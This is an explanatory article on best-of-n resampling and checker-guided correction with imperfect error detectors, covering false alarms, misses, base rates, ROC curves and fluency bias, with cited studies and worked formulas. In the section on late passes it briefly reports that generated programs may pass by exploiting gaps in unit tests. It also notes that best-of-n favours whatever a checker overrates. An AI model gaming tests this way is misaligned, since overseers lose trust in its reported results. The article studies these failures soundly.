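# Best-of-n Resampling and Guided Correction with an Imperfect Error Detector

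## What an error detector does and the two mistakes it makes

Language models write readable text that is sometimes wrong. One common remedy is to have a second program, called an error detector, check the text for errors. Best-of-n resampling and guided correction are two ways to use its results. How well either works depends heavily on how often the detector misses real errors and how often it flags correct text as wrong.

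Suppose a language model reads the notes on a patient's hospital stay and writes a summary. The summary contains the phrase "leg ultrasound negative", but the notes mention no such scan. An error detector compares the two texts and flags the phrase. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, the model then rewrites the flagged part. The detector checks the new version, and the process repeats until the detector flags nothing more or the system reaches its limit on rounds. The system could instead discard the summary and generate a new one.

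The generator is the model that writes the drafts, and the checker is the error detector. Resampling means drawing more independent drafts and using the checker's verdict or score to choose one. In accept/reject resampling, the system draws drafts until one passes or the system reaches a limit. In best-of-n, it draws n drafts and keeps the one with the best score. Guided correction keeps the existing draft and uses the checker's findings to decide where to change it or how. In the hospital example, the checker was right. If the notes had recorded the scan in different words, the same flag could have led the system to replace a correct summary.

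### Kinds of checker

The simplest checkers are hand-written rules. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) uses a pattern matcher to look for invented numbers in financial text, and compares the matcher's results with human labels. Unit tests do the same job for program code, which either passes or fails.

Trained models can check wording that no rule anticipates. An entailment model takes a source and a claim and estimates whether the source supports the claim. HHEM-2.1-Open, a widely used checker, returns a consistency score for a pair of texts. Other trained checkers also locate errors and suggest corrections. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) presents FAVA, which retrieves documents, marks the wrong passages, labels each with one of six error types and suggests edits. In an example from *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues,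 2025), a model lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as three pre-trained language models, and the checker reports a factual recall error, marks "TF-IDF" and offers a corrected sentence with RoBERTa in its place.

In machine translation, the usual checker is a quality estimation (QE) metric, a model that scores a translation against its source without needing a reference translation. A general language model can also serve as a checker with a suitable prompt. The checker in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) receives a financial text, a list of its key facts and a summary, and returns a yes/no flag, a severity rating and an explanation for each doubtful claim. The system runs this check twice and flags the summary if either run flags it, which should catch more errors but also produce more wrong flags.

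A checker's output limits how a system can use it. Accept/reject resampling needs only a pass/fail verdict, best-of-n needs a score that can rank drafts, and guided correction works best when the checker marks the suspect passage. Checking smaller units of text can also catch more errors. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), a checker passed most summaries when it judged them whole, but caught small local errors much better when it judged them segment by segment.

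It is hard to say which kind of detector is most accurate, because the ranking changes with the test. On a test set in which half the texts contained an error, Xu and colleagues' trained checker was right 89% of the time and a prompted GPT-4o was right 63% of the time. But the errors in that set were artificially inserted by the same kind of process as those in the checker's training data. On FaithBench, a benchmark of summaries by recent language models, the trained checker scored 52% and GPT-4o scored 56%, while guessing would score 50%.

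### False alarms and misses

An error detector makes a mistake when it flags correct text (a false alarm) or passes text that contains an error (a miss). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct texts that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of erroneous texts that it passes.

A checker can miss few errors and still flag many correct cases. In a 50-sample comparison with human labels, the financial pattern matcher missed only 1.1% of the most overt errors but flagged 13% of the correct cases. Six of the seven false alarms came from figures that the model had copied correctly and written in a form such as "$X million". On the harder task of judging whether the source supported the size of a number, the same checker missed 47% of the errors.

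Detectors also raise false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of text. *HalluDetect* (2025) ran two off-the-shelf checkers on a legal chatbot's replies. The checkers caught 97% and 98% of the hallucinations, but only 31% and 28% of their flags were correct. The replies often contained suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, and the checkers, which were designed for single-turn question answering, flagged these as unsupported claims.

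The usual names for these mistakes, "false positive" and "false negative", are confusing because they swap meanings between error-detection papers and papers on verifiers, which are checkers that accept or reject an answer. Error-detection papers call a flag a "positive", while verifier papers call an acceptance a "positive".

| What happens | Error-detection papers | Verifier papers |
|---|---|---|
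| Checker flags wrong text | true positive | true negative |
| Checker flags correct text (false alarm) | false positive | false negative |
| Checker passes wrong text (miss) | false negative | false positive |
| Checker passes correct text | true negative | true positive |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, follow the verifier usage. They write that a proof checker's false negatives "are less of a problem", since one can generate more samples until a true positive turns up. In error-detection terms, a detector's false positives are less of a problem, since one can draw more drafts until a true negative turns up. A reader who applies the original sentence to an error detector without swapping the terms would wrongly conclude that misses are the less serious mistake.

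The word "verifier" does not settle the usage either. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) uses "false positives" for a verifier's objections to sound mathematics. Xu and colleagues switch between the two senses within a few lines. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a third sense, defining the false-positive rate as the share of flags that are wrong. By that definition, the rate can rise while the checker improves. In its tests, when GPT-5.5 had a more structured prompt for reviewing machine-learning papers, its false flags fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

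### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Recall is the share of errors that the checker flags, or one minus the miss rate. Flag precision is the share of flagged texts or passages that contain an error. The chatbot checkers above had very high recall and low flag precision.

A checker that returns a score also needs a threshold, the error score at which it flags a draft. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct drafts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, while a good checker's curve bends towards the corner where recall is complete and there are no false alarms. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen bad draft gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect checker.

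Moving the threshold only moves the system along the curve. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore distinguishes a checker's ability to discriminate from the strictness with which someone applies it. Adjusting the threshold can correct the strictness, but a flat curve requires a better checker. The paper's experiments also show that the curve depends on the generator's settings. They scored a model's answers to trivia questions by the model's own average token probability. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the output more random, from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the area under the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.74 to 0.81, even though its answers became less accurate.

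A single area can also overstate how useful a checker is for best-of-n. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured a language model that scores software patches and found an area of 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 within a task. The checker generally gave higher scores on easier tasks, which helps it tell good patches from bad ones across tasks. This doesn't help with best-of-n, which only chooses between drafts for the same task.

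### Base rates and flag precision

Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on how common errors are. Flag precision does. Write b for the share of drafts that are bad, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

flag precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

A checker might catch 85% of bad drafts and flag 10% of good ones. If 20% of 1,000 drafts are bad, it flags 170 of the 200 bad drafts and 80 of the 800 good ones, so 68% of its flags are right. If only 1% are bad, the same checker at the same threshold flags an average of 8.5 bad drafts and 99 good ones, so about 8% of its flags are right. For half its flags to be right when 1% of drafts are bad, it would have to flag less than 0.9% of good drafts while still catching 85% of bad ones.

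Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect outside language. Their detector looked for economic announcements in stock-index futures prices, and official calendars showed which detections were real. They ran it on three sets of dates in which 100%, 82% and 10% of the candidates were real announcements, and 0%, 9% and 82% of its detections were false, respectively. Averaging its precision on the first two sets would have predicted 96% precision on the third. The measured precision was 18%, and the formula gave 17.7%.

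Much the same happens with real text. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a checker on peer reviews of scientific papers into which a language model had inserted false claims. On a test set in which about half the reviews had been altered this way, 90% of the checker's flags were right. Two experts then read 1,161 authentic reviews and found 20 hallucinations. The checker caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so only 7% of its flags were right. Most of the drop in precision came from errors being rarer in the authentic reviews. If recall and the false-alarm rate had stayed the same, about one flag in seven would have been right. The rest of the drop came from the false-alarm rate, which roughly doubled to 22% on authentic reviews. Recall and false-alarm rate are therefore safer than precision to carry from one setting to another, but they can shift too.

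Claude Opus 4.7, prompted for the same task, caught 17 of the 20 errors with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which amounts to about three false alarms and a flag precision of 85%. Twenty errors are too few to rank the two checkers on recall, but their false-alarm rates differ greatly, and when errors are rare, that difference determines whether a flag can be trusted.

A checker can therefore become less useful as its generator improves. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a pass multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by a fixed factor, which is the rate at which the checker passes correct drafts divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. For the checker in the worked example, the factor is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. If 80% of drafts are good, a pass raises the chance of correctness to 96%. If 99% are good, a pass raises it to 99.8%. The benefit falls from 16 percentage points to less than one,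 while the number of false alarms per 1,000 drafts rises from 80 to 99. In guided correction, each false alarm can prompt a needless edit to correct text. Misses also limit what resampling can achieve.

The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 generators on short programming tasks, using the original unit tests as the checker and a larger test suite as the ground truth. The miss rate, the share of wrong programs that passed the checker, rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more "false positives" among weaker models, because they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. A weak model writes so many wrong programs that, even at a low miss rate, they make up much of what passes.

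When a checker returns a score, part of this problem is a stale threshold. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to reset. Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong answers to mathematics questions passed a fixed threshold more often than a weaker model's for 16 of 19 scoring models. After he reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the count dropped to 9 of 19, about what chance would give.

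### Fluency

Readers want a text to be fluent as well as accurate. Fluency is how natural and well-formed a text reads, whether or not it is true, and one can improve while the other gets worse. When Seethakantha and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on summaries written by clinicians, its fluency rating rose from 4.05 to 4.53, but its hallucinations also rose from 29 to 57.

The most careful way to measure fluency is human error annotation. Readers mark each fault and record its type and severity, which separates awkward wording from wrong content. Ratings are quicker. For example, people scored the 1,600 machine-written news summaries in SummEval from 1 to 5 for fluency and, separately, for factual consistency. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) uses SummEval to test a checker.

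The substitute that needs little compute is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) calculates it by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it, then changing the sign and exponentiating. Text with low perplexity is predictable and often fluent, but not necessarily correct. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves for a broad class of language models that if the model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that it gets wrong.

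Predictable text is also not always fluent. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency scores from a language-model judge, after checking the judge against human ratings on a scale from 0 to 2. Text that repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" scored as highly predictable, while original, well-written prose scored as surprising. A crude measure, the ratio of different words to total words, tracked fluency far better, with a correlation of 0.81. However, the experiments included methods that push a model into loops, so this ratio may do less well on subtler damage.

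*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes faults in perplexity that probably cause more trouble with edited text. Short texts tend to get higher perplexity than long ones, and punctuation marks alone can shift the value a good deal. A correction that deletes a flagged sentence could therefore look like a loss of fluency just because it shortens the text.

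## Drawing several drafts and keeping one that passes

In resampling, the checker selects one of the generator's drafts and the reader gets it unchanged, so the result can't be better than the best draft drawn. How close it comes to that draft in quality depends on the checker's mistakes, and for accept/reject resampling their effect is simple enough to work out by hand.

### The two procedures

Accept/reject resampling goes like this:

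1. Set a limit N on the number of drafts and, if the checker returns a score, a threshold for passing.
2. Draw a draft from the generator.
3. Run the checker. If the draft passes, return it and stop.
4. If the draft fails, discard it and draw again from the same prompt, without telling the generator what was wrong.
5. If all N drafts fail, apply a fallback rule.

Papers differ on what to do when every draft fails. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, return an empty answer and count it as wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also return an empty answer but score it as neither a gain nor a loss, which makes sense where a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, return the last draft.

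Best-of-n has fewer steps:

1. Draw n drafts from the same prompt, all at once if the hardware allows.
2. Score every draft with the checker.
3. Return the draft with the best score, breaking ties at random.

Best-of-n always returns a draft, even when every draft is bad. A system that should sometimes return nothing needs an extra rule, such as returning the best draft only if its score passes a threshold.

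### The success formula

Let p be the chance that a draft is correct, t the chance that a correct draft passes the checker, and f the chance that a wrong draft passes. So t is one minus the false-alarm rate and f is the miss rate. (The formula for flag precision used f for the false-alarm rate instead.)

A single draft is correct and passes with probability a = tp. It passes at all, whether correct or wrong, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). The system returns a correct draft on draw k if the first k − 1 drafts fail and draft k is both correct and accepted, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · a. Adding this up over N draws gives a geometric series:

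success after N draws = a + (1 − s)a + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)a = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one draft passes, and a/s is the share of passing drafts that are correct. Drawing more drafts raises the first factor towards 1 but doesn't change a/s, so the chance of success can't exceed a/s.

Iyengar derives the same formula for a system that draws all N drafts and then picks at random among those that pass, so stopping at the first draft that passes works just as well. In simulations on programming-contest tasks, early stopping succeeded about as often and used 5–25% less of the budget.

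The checker from the earlier worked example passes 90% of correct drafts and 15% of wrong ones. The table shows what a system using this checker returns if it gives no answer when no draft passes.

| Generator | Outcome | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | correct draft | 0.720 | 0.900 | 0.956 | 0.960 |
| | wrong draft | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| | nothing | 0.250 | 0.062 | 0.004 | 0 |
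| p = 0.2 | correct draft | 0.180 | 0.306 | 0.456 | 0.600 |
| | wrong draft | 0.120 | 0.204 | 0.304 | 0.400 |
| | nothing | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.240 | 0 |

The good generator gets nearly all the benefit of resampling within four drafts. The weak one needs more than four, and its accuracy never exceeds 60% no matter how many drafts are drawn. A generator that is right 65% of the time without a checker would be more accurate.

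Filtering a single draft lowers the success rate. The good generator succeeds 80% of the time without the checker but 72% of the time with it, because the checker rejects some correct drafts and there is no second draft to use instead. Iyengar found the same effect in software agents that fix reported bugs. With one attempt per bug, filtering with a language-model checker lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

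If every draft fails the check, returning the last one recovers some of this loss. A rejected draft from the good generator is still correct 32% of the time, so with two draws this fallback raises success from 0.90 to 0.92. A rejected draft from the weak generator is correct only 3% of the time, so returning nothing is usually better.

The ceilings match the odds rule's result for a single pass. Drawing more drafts does not multiply the odds again, because each new draft starts from the generator's own odds.

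Lu and colleagues call the difference between the ceiling and the generator's unaided accuracy the "verifier gain". It is 16 percentage points for the good generator above and 40 for the weak one. They compared the predicted gain with results from actual accept/reject runs for all 144 pairings of 12 generators with 12 checkers, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more, and the match was closer at ten attempts than at three, as expected of a limit. A single round of checking on labelled answers is enough to estimate the gain.

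### What misses and false alarms cost

Dividing the top and bottom of a/s by tp gives

ceiling = 1 / (1 + (f/t) · (1 − p)/p)

The checker affects the ceiling only through the ratio f/t. A reasonably good checker already has t close to 1, so removing its false alarms gains little, but its miss rate f can still fall a lot. For the weak generator, removing every false alarm raises the ceiling from 0.60 to 0.625, while halving the miss rate instead raises it to 0.75.

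False alarms mostly increase the number of draws needed. Dorner and colleagues note that, with no limit on draws, the average number until one passes is 1/s. This average is 1.3 for the good generator and 3.3 for the weak one. If the checker could never pass a wrong draft, as with a proof checker, the ceiling would be 1 for any t above zero. Cutting t from 0.90 to 0.45 would then only double the average number of draws for the weak generator, from 5.6 to 11.1.

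The advice that false alarms matter less has limits, because when the checker also misses errors, halving t lowers the ceiling exactly as much as doubling f. A checker that passed only 45% of correct drafts would lower the weak generator's ceiling from 0.60 to 0.43.

How evenly false alarms are spread also matters. If a generator always writes a certain figure as "$X million" and the checker always flags that form, t is zero on that task and drawing more drafts doesn't help. Stroebl and colleagues mention that a checker could reject every correct solution, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. This seems a more serious worry for text checkers that react to wording than for proof checkers.

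Raising the ceiling therefore means lowering f/t, but repeating the same kind of check doesn't reliably lower it. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the vote passed more correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), and the average ceiling per task hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting confirmed the mistake. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the vote passed a quarter fewer wrong answers, and success rose by 1.2 points with 4 drafts and 4.8 points with 64.

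A larger detector is not necessarily better either. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trained detectors with 7 and 13 billion parameters, five times each, and one run of each size failed. In the remaining runs, the larger detector scored 3.93 points higher on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but the results varied too much between runs to establish a consistent benefit.

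A checker probably works better if it comes from a different model family than the generator. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the two came from different families, and the smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a closely related model had written it. Some stronger models also check their work while writing it, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Gains were larger on mathematics and logic than on factual questions, so these results may overstate how well a general model can check ordinary prose.

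### Why late passes are less reliable

The formula holds for one task at a time. Over a set of tasks, one has to calculate success for each task and then average, because plugging in the average p overestimates success. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

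Uneven difficulty also makes late passes less reliable, on average, than early ones, even though the generator and checker stay the same. Easy tasks tend to pass early and need no more draws. The tasks still running at the fifth draw are mostly hard ones, where correct drafts are rare and a draft that passes is more likely to contain an error the checker missed.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this with short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original unit tests as the checker and the much larger test suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the ground truth. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. To isolate the effect of misses, the researchers excluded tasks on which the original tests rejected a program that the larger suite accepted. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth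 of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

As the formula predicts, weaker models had lower ceilings, because a larger share of their programs that passed were wrong. Several had ceilings below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so they could not match it however many drafts they drew.

Weaker models write more wrong programs, which is enough to explain why a larger share of their passing programs is wrong. Suppose Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and that all correct programs pass. If the tests miss 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's, as measured, then about 12% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs are wrong and about 3% of GPT-4o's. The researchers suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests, but the miss rates suggest the opposite, because GPT-4o's wrong programs pass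 far more often.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests why a strong model's individual errors get through. After an early mistake, a strong model continues consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. Weak models contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. A better generator therefore raises both p, which raises the ceiling, and f, which lowers it. In these experiments, the gain in p outweighed the rise in f.

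To find the best limit on draws, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and counted returning no program as zero. They assigned no penalty for computation. With a penalty of 4 for wrong programs, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models tested. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. Raising the limit never lowers the success rate, but it lowers the net value once late passes are likely to do more harm than good.

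In their simplified model, the share of wrong programs among those that pass can rise quickly with each draw. Using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of tasks as easy, where a draft is correct with probability p = 0.87, and 42% as hard, where p = 0.13. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply that about 16% of the programs that pass on the first draw are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two draws.

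In the actual runs, wrong passes rose sharply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain why. The limit of five applies to these models at that cost and shouldn't serve as a general rule.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in written mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per problem and used a checker that compared the final answer to a reference. Mathematicians then reread passing solutions without knowing how many draws each had taken. They judged 28% wrong where two draws were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. With 100 solutions in each group, the step from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the overall rise is probably real. Two language-model judges found lower error rates that rose in the same order. The rates are high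 partly because the checker checks only the final answer and so passes lucky guesses.

Wrong answers that pass can be worse in other ways too. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to solve each task while following a style rule: a naming convention such as camelCase, a limit on the length of lines and functions, or a comment on every line. Among programs that passed the original tests, the wrong ones broke these rules more often than the correct ones, for every model and every rule. This suggests that a program with a hidden error is also more likely to have faults that no test covers. It doesn't show that resampling damages style, since both groups had passed the same tests.

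The errors were often ordinary. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

### Best-of-n and the very highest scores

The success of accept/reject resampling depends on how reliable the checker is across all the drafts it passes. As n grows, best-of-n picks drafts with higher scores, so its success eventually depends only on how often the checker's very highest scores are right.

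For n = 2 the whole range still counts. Best-of-2 succeeds if both drafts are correct, or if one is correct and the checker ranks it above the wrong one. Dorner and colleagues write this as

success of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p) · A

where A is the area under the ROC curve. The pass/fail checker in the worked example has an area of 0.875 if one counts ties as half, so best-of-2 succeeds 92% of the time with the good generator. This matches the accept/reject figure for two draws when the system returns the last failed draft, because with pass/fail scores the two procedures come to the same thing.

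Best-of-n can fail often at large n even when the checker has a large area under the ROC curve. Suppose a generator is right half the time, and a checker gives most correct drafts a score of 8 and most wrong ones a 5, but gives a 10 to 1% of correct drafts and 3% of wrong ones. The area is 0.97, which would count as excellent. Best-of-2 succeeds 74% of the time and best-of-6 90%. But as n grows, it becomes more likely that some draft scores 10, and three quarters of the 10s are wrong. Success falls to 79% at n = 16 and 35% at n = 100, and approaches 25% as n increases further. Accept/reject resampling with a threshold of 8 would be right 97% of the time and need about two draws on average.

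A large n therefore favours whatever the checker overrates, which can be a writing style as well as a type of error. With real checkers, choosing the highest-scoring draft can help or hurt. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many weak checkers. On MATH-500, the draft with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for language-model judges that accept or reject drafts. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, against 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

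### The two procedures at equal cost

Dorner and colleagues proved that accept/reject resampling does at least as well as best-of-n with the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave, so that tightening the threshold never makes a pass less reliable. Their curve plots the share of correct drafts that pass against the share of wrong drafts that pass. The area under it is the same as before, but the strictest thresholds, which let almost nothing through, are now at the bottom left.

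If the checker is perfect and half of all drafts are correct, best-of-2 succeeds 75% of the time, since both drafts are wrong in a quarter of cases. Accept/reject resampling without a limit also uses two drafts on average, but it always succeeds. Best-of-2 draws two drafts every time, whereas resampling stops after one if it is correct and keeps drawing if the first two are wrong.

The same happens with an imperfect checker. For the weak generator in the worked example, accept/reject resampling without a limit succeeds 60% of the time, which is its ceiling, with an average of 3.3 draws, while best-of-4 succeeds 46% of the time.

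The advantage disappears as the budget grows. With very strict thresholds or very large n, both procedures only return drafts with the highest scores, and both approach the same limit:

limit = m·p / (m·p + 1 − p)

Here m is the slope of the curve at the bottom left, which is a correct draft's chance of getting a top score divided by a wrong draft's. For the checker that overrates some drafts, m is 1/3, which gives the 25% found above. Best-of-n could get worse with more drafts because that checker's curve doesn't bend steadily. When each draft is either right or wrong and the curve bends steadily, extra drafts never make the result worse.

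With a small budget, results depend on the other end of the curve, where the checker rejects only the worst drafts. A checker can be good at one end and poor at the other, so early results are a bad guide to later ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even when the curve bends steadily, the same early gains from accept/reject resampling can be followed by no further improvement or by eventual perfect accuracy. A plot of accuracy against the number of draws is not enough alone to predict which will happen. That also requires the scores of labelled drafts, as in a pilot for planning the budget.

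The experiments used language models to score answers to mathematics questions from 0 to 10. On individual questions, with 1,000 answers each, the predicted success rates were close to the measured ones. On the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with at most 25 draws per question, accept/reject resampling did better at small compute budgets, and best-of-n caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, checkers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at small compute budgets and differed only at larger ones.

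The theory compares average compute, which is not always the most important constraint on a system. Accept/reject resampling draws drafts one at a time, so a hard case can keep a user waiting, and the total compute depends on how often drafts pass. Best-of-n draws a fixed number of drafts and can draw them all in parallel. A service with a strict time limit may reasonably choose best-of-n even though it wastes drafts.

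### Choosing between texts

Most of these results come from code and mathematics, where correctness is easy to establish. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on ordinary prose in *RAGTruth*. They collected nearly 18,000 answers, summaries and business descriptions that six language models had written from supplied documents, and people marked every passage that the documents did not support. They trained a Llama-2-13B detector on these labels.

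On the test set, the trained detector caught 80.7% of the responses that contained a hallucination, and 76.9% of the responses it flagged contained one. GPT-4-turbo with a prompt caught 97.9%, but only 46.9% of its flags were right. Locating the error within a response was harder. Measured by characters, the trained detector found 50.2% of the unsupported text, and 55.6% of the text it marked was unsupported.

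For each of 450 test cases, the researchers took one response from each of two models with similar error rates and used the detector to choose between them. They tried keeping the response with fewer flagged passages, and also tried a stricter rule that accepted only a response with no flags.

| Pair of models | Random choice | Fewer flags | No flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.4% hallucinated | 41.1% | 19.3% (328 of 450 cases answered) |
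| GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | 9.8% hallucinated | 5.6% | 4.8% (448 of 450 cases answered) |

The fall to 19.3% for the weaker pair is less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from withholding answers. Choosing the response with fewer flags gave about 265 clean responses and 185 with hallucinations. Accepting only responses with no flags gave about 265 clean responses, 63 with hallucinations and 122 cases without an answer. The stricter rule withheld bad responses but found no additional clean ones. That is useful if giving no answer is acceptable, but it is a different benefit from better selection, which accounts for the rise from about 214 clean responses to 265.

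The researchers suggest drawing more candidates for the 122 unanswered cases. That should help, but these cases are probably the hardest, so more than 19.3% of the responses that pass in later draws should be expected to contain hallucinations. The stronger pair left hardly any cases unanswered, and using the detector to choose between two drafts still cut the number of bad responses from about 44 to 25.

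These models are now old. A more recent paper, *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026), tested ways of choosing the best of 16 news summaries. One method used only a checker that compares each summary with the article. Another gave the checker a quarter of the weight and gave the rest to agreement with 64 further summaries from the same model, on the theory that an invented detail is unlikely to appear in many of them.

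Using the checker alone to choose a summary helped when the candidates were sampled at random from three older summarisation models. Choosing CNN/DailyMail summaries with a checker called FENICE raised the average score from a second checker, FIZZ, from 39.4 to 55.8. The two checkers work on similar principles, so part of this gain may reflect a shared bias. Overlap with human-written summaries, measured by ROUGE-1, rose only from 40.0 to 40.5. Choosing the candidates with the highest ROUGE-1 would have given 51.9, so the pool contained much better summaries by that measure than the ones FENICE chose.

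When the candidates came from a search for varied but probable summaries, using the checker alone raised the FIZZ score only from 68.4 to 68.9 and lowered ROUGE-1 from 36.4 to 35.7. Adding agreement brought ROUGE-1 back up to 36.5. The combined method also scored well on an entailment measure called MENLI, but partly because it uses MENLI to calculate agreement. Human readers preferred its summaries to those of the other systems, which is better evidence that agreement catches some errors the checker misses.

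## How selecting by a flawed checker lowers text quality

The success formula treats all correct drafts as equally good, but one may be fuller, clearer or more natural than another. If a checker flags some kinds of correct text more often than others, the system discards more of that text, so it is less common in the output than in the generator's drafts.

### Why some correct texts disappear

Checkers tend to raise false alarms on particular features of a text. The financial pattern matcher raised most of its false alarms on figures in the form "$X million", and the checkers on the legal chatbot wrongly flagged suggestions and questions. Rare names, idiom and dialect can also trigger false alarms, for instance if the checker's training data contained few correct examples of them.

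A system that rejects any draft with a flagged sentence rejects long correct drafts more often than short ones, even if the checker is equally likely to flag any correct sentence. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences, each independently, the system rejects about 10% of correct drafts with five sentences and 33% of those with twenty.

Accept/reject resampling lowers the share of fuller drafts, those with more detail or more varied wording, when the checker wrongly flags them more often than plain ones. Suppose half of the generator's correct drafts are plain and half are fuller, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of the plain ones and 35% of the fuller ones. Out of 100 drafts of each kind, 95 plain and 65 fuller ones pass, so the share of fuller drafts falls from 50% to 65/160, or about 41%.

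This share doesn't depend on the number of draws, because the system stops at the first draft that passes, and a correct draft that passes has the same 41% chance of being fuller whether it came first or tenth. The checker multiplies the odds of a fuller draft by 0.65/0.95, or about 0.68. If the system also required a pass from a second checker with the same bias but otherwise independent mistakes, the odds would be multiplied by 0.68 again, and 32% of accepted drafts would be fuller.

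The average false-alarm rate, which is 20% here, does not show this change in the mix. A checker that wrongly flagged 20% of each kind would have the same success rate but leave the mix at 50%.

The calculation assumes that every task produces plain and fuller correct drafts in equal numbers, that drafts are independent, and that the system returns nothing if the checker rejects every draft. Some tasks may have only fuller correct drafts. With no plain correct drafts to select, the system more often returns no answer. Even if every draft is correct, the checker would reject both of two drafts 12% of the time on such a task, compared with 0.25% on a task where all drafts are plain.

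Toxicity filters are an early example. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that methods for making language models less toxic especially damaged their handling of language used by marginalised groups, such as African-American English. They traced the problem to misleading associations in the toxicity data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that after strong measures against toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. This is to be expected, because when little toxic text is left, a larger share of the high scores will be false positives.

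### How a weak correlation grows under best-of-n

In best-of-n, the effect of a bias increases with n, because the winning score gets higher. Suppose that, among the drafts for one task, the checker's score and fluency follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Higher scores are better, and both quantities are in standard deviations from their means. Then

fluency = r × score + remainder

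where the remainder averages zero and is independent of the score. Choosing by score leaves the average remainder at zero, so

expected fluency of the chosen draft = r × expected maximum of n standard normal values

The table shows the result for a weak negative correlation of −0.2. The last column applies the same formula to accuracy, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between accuracy and the score.

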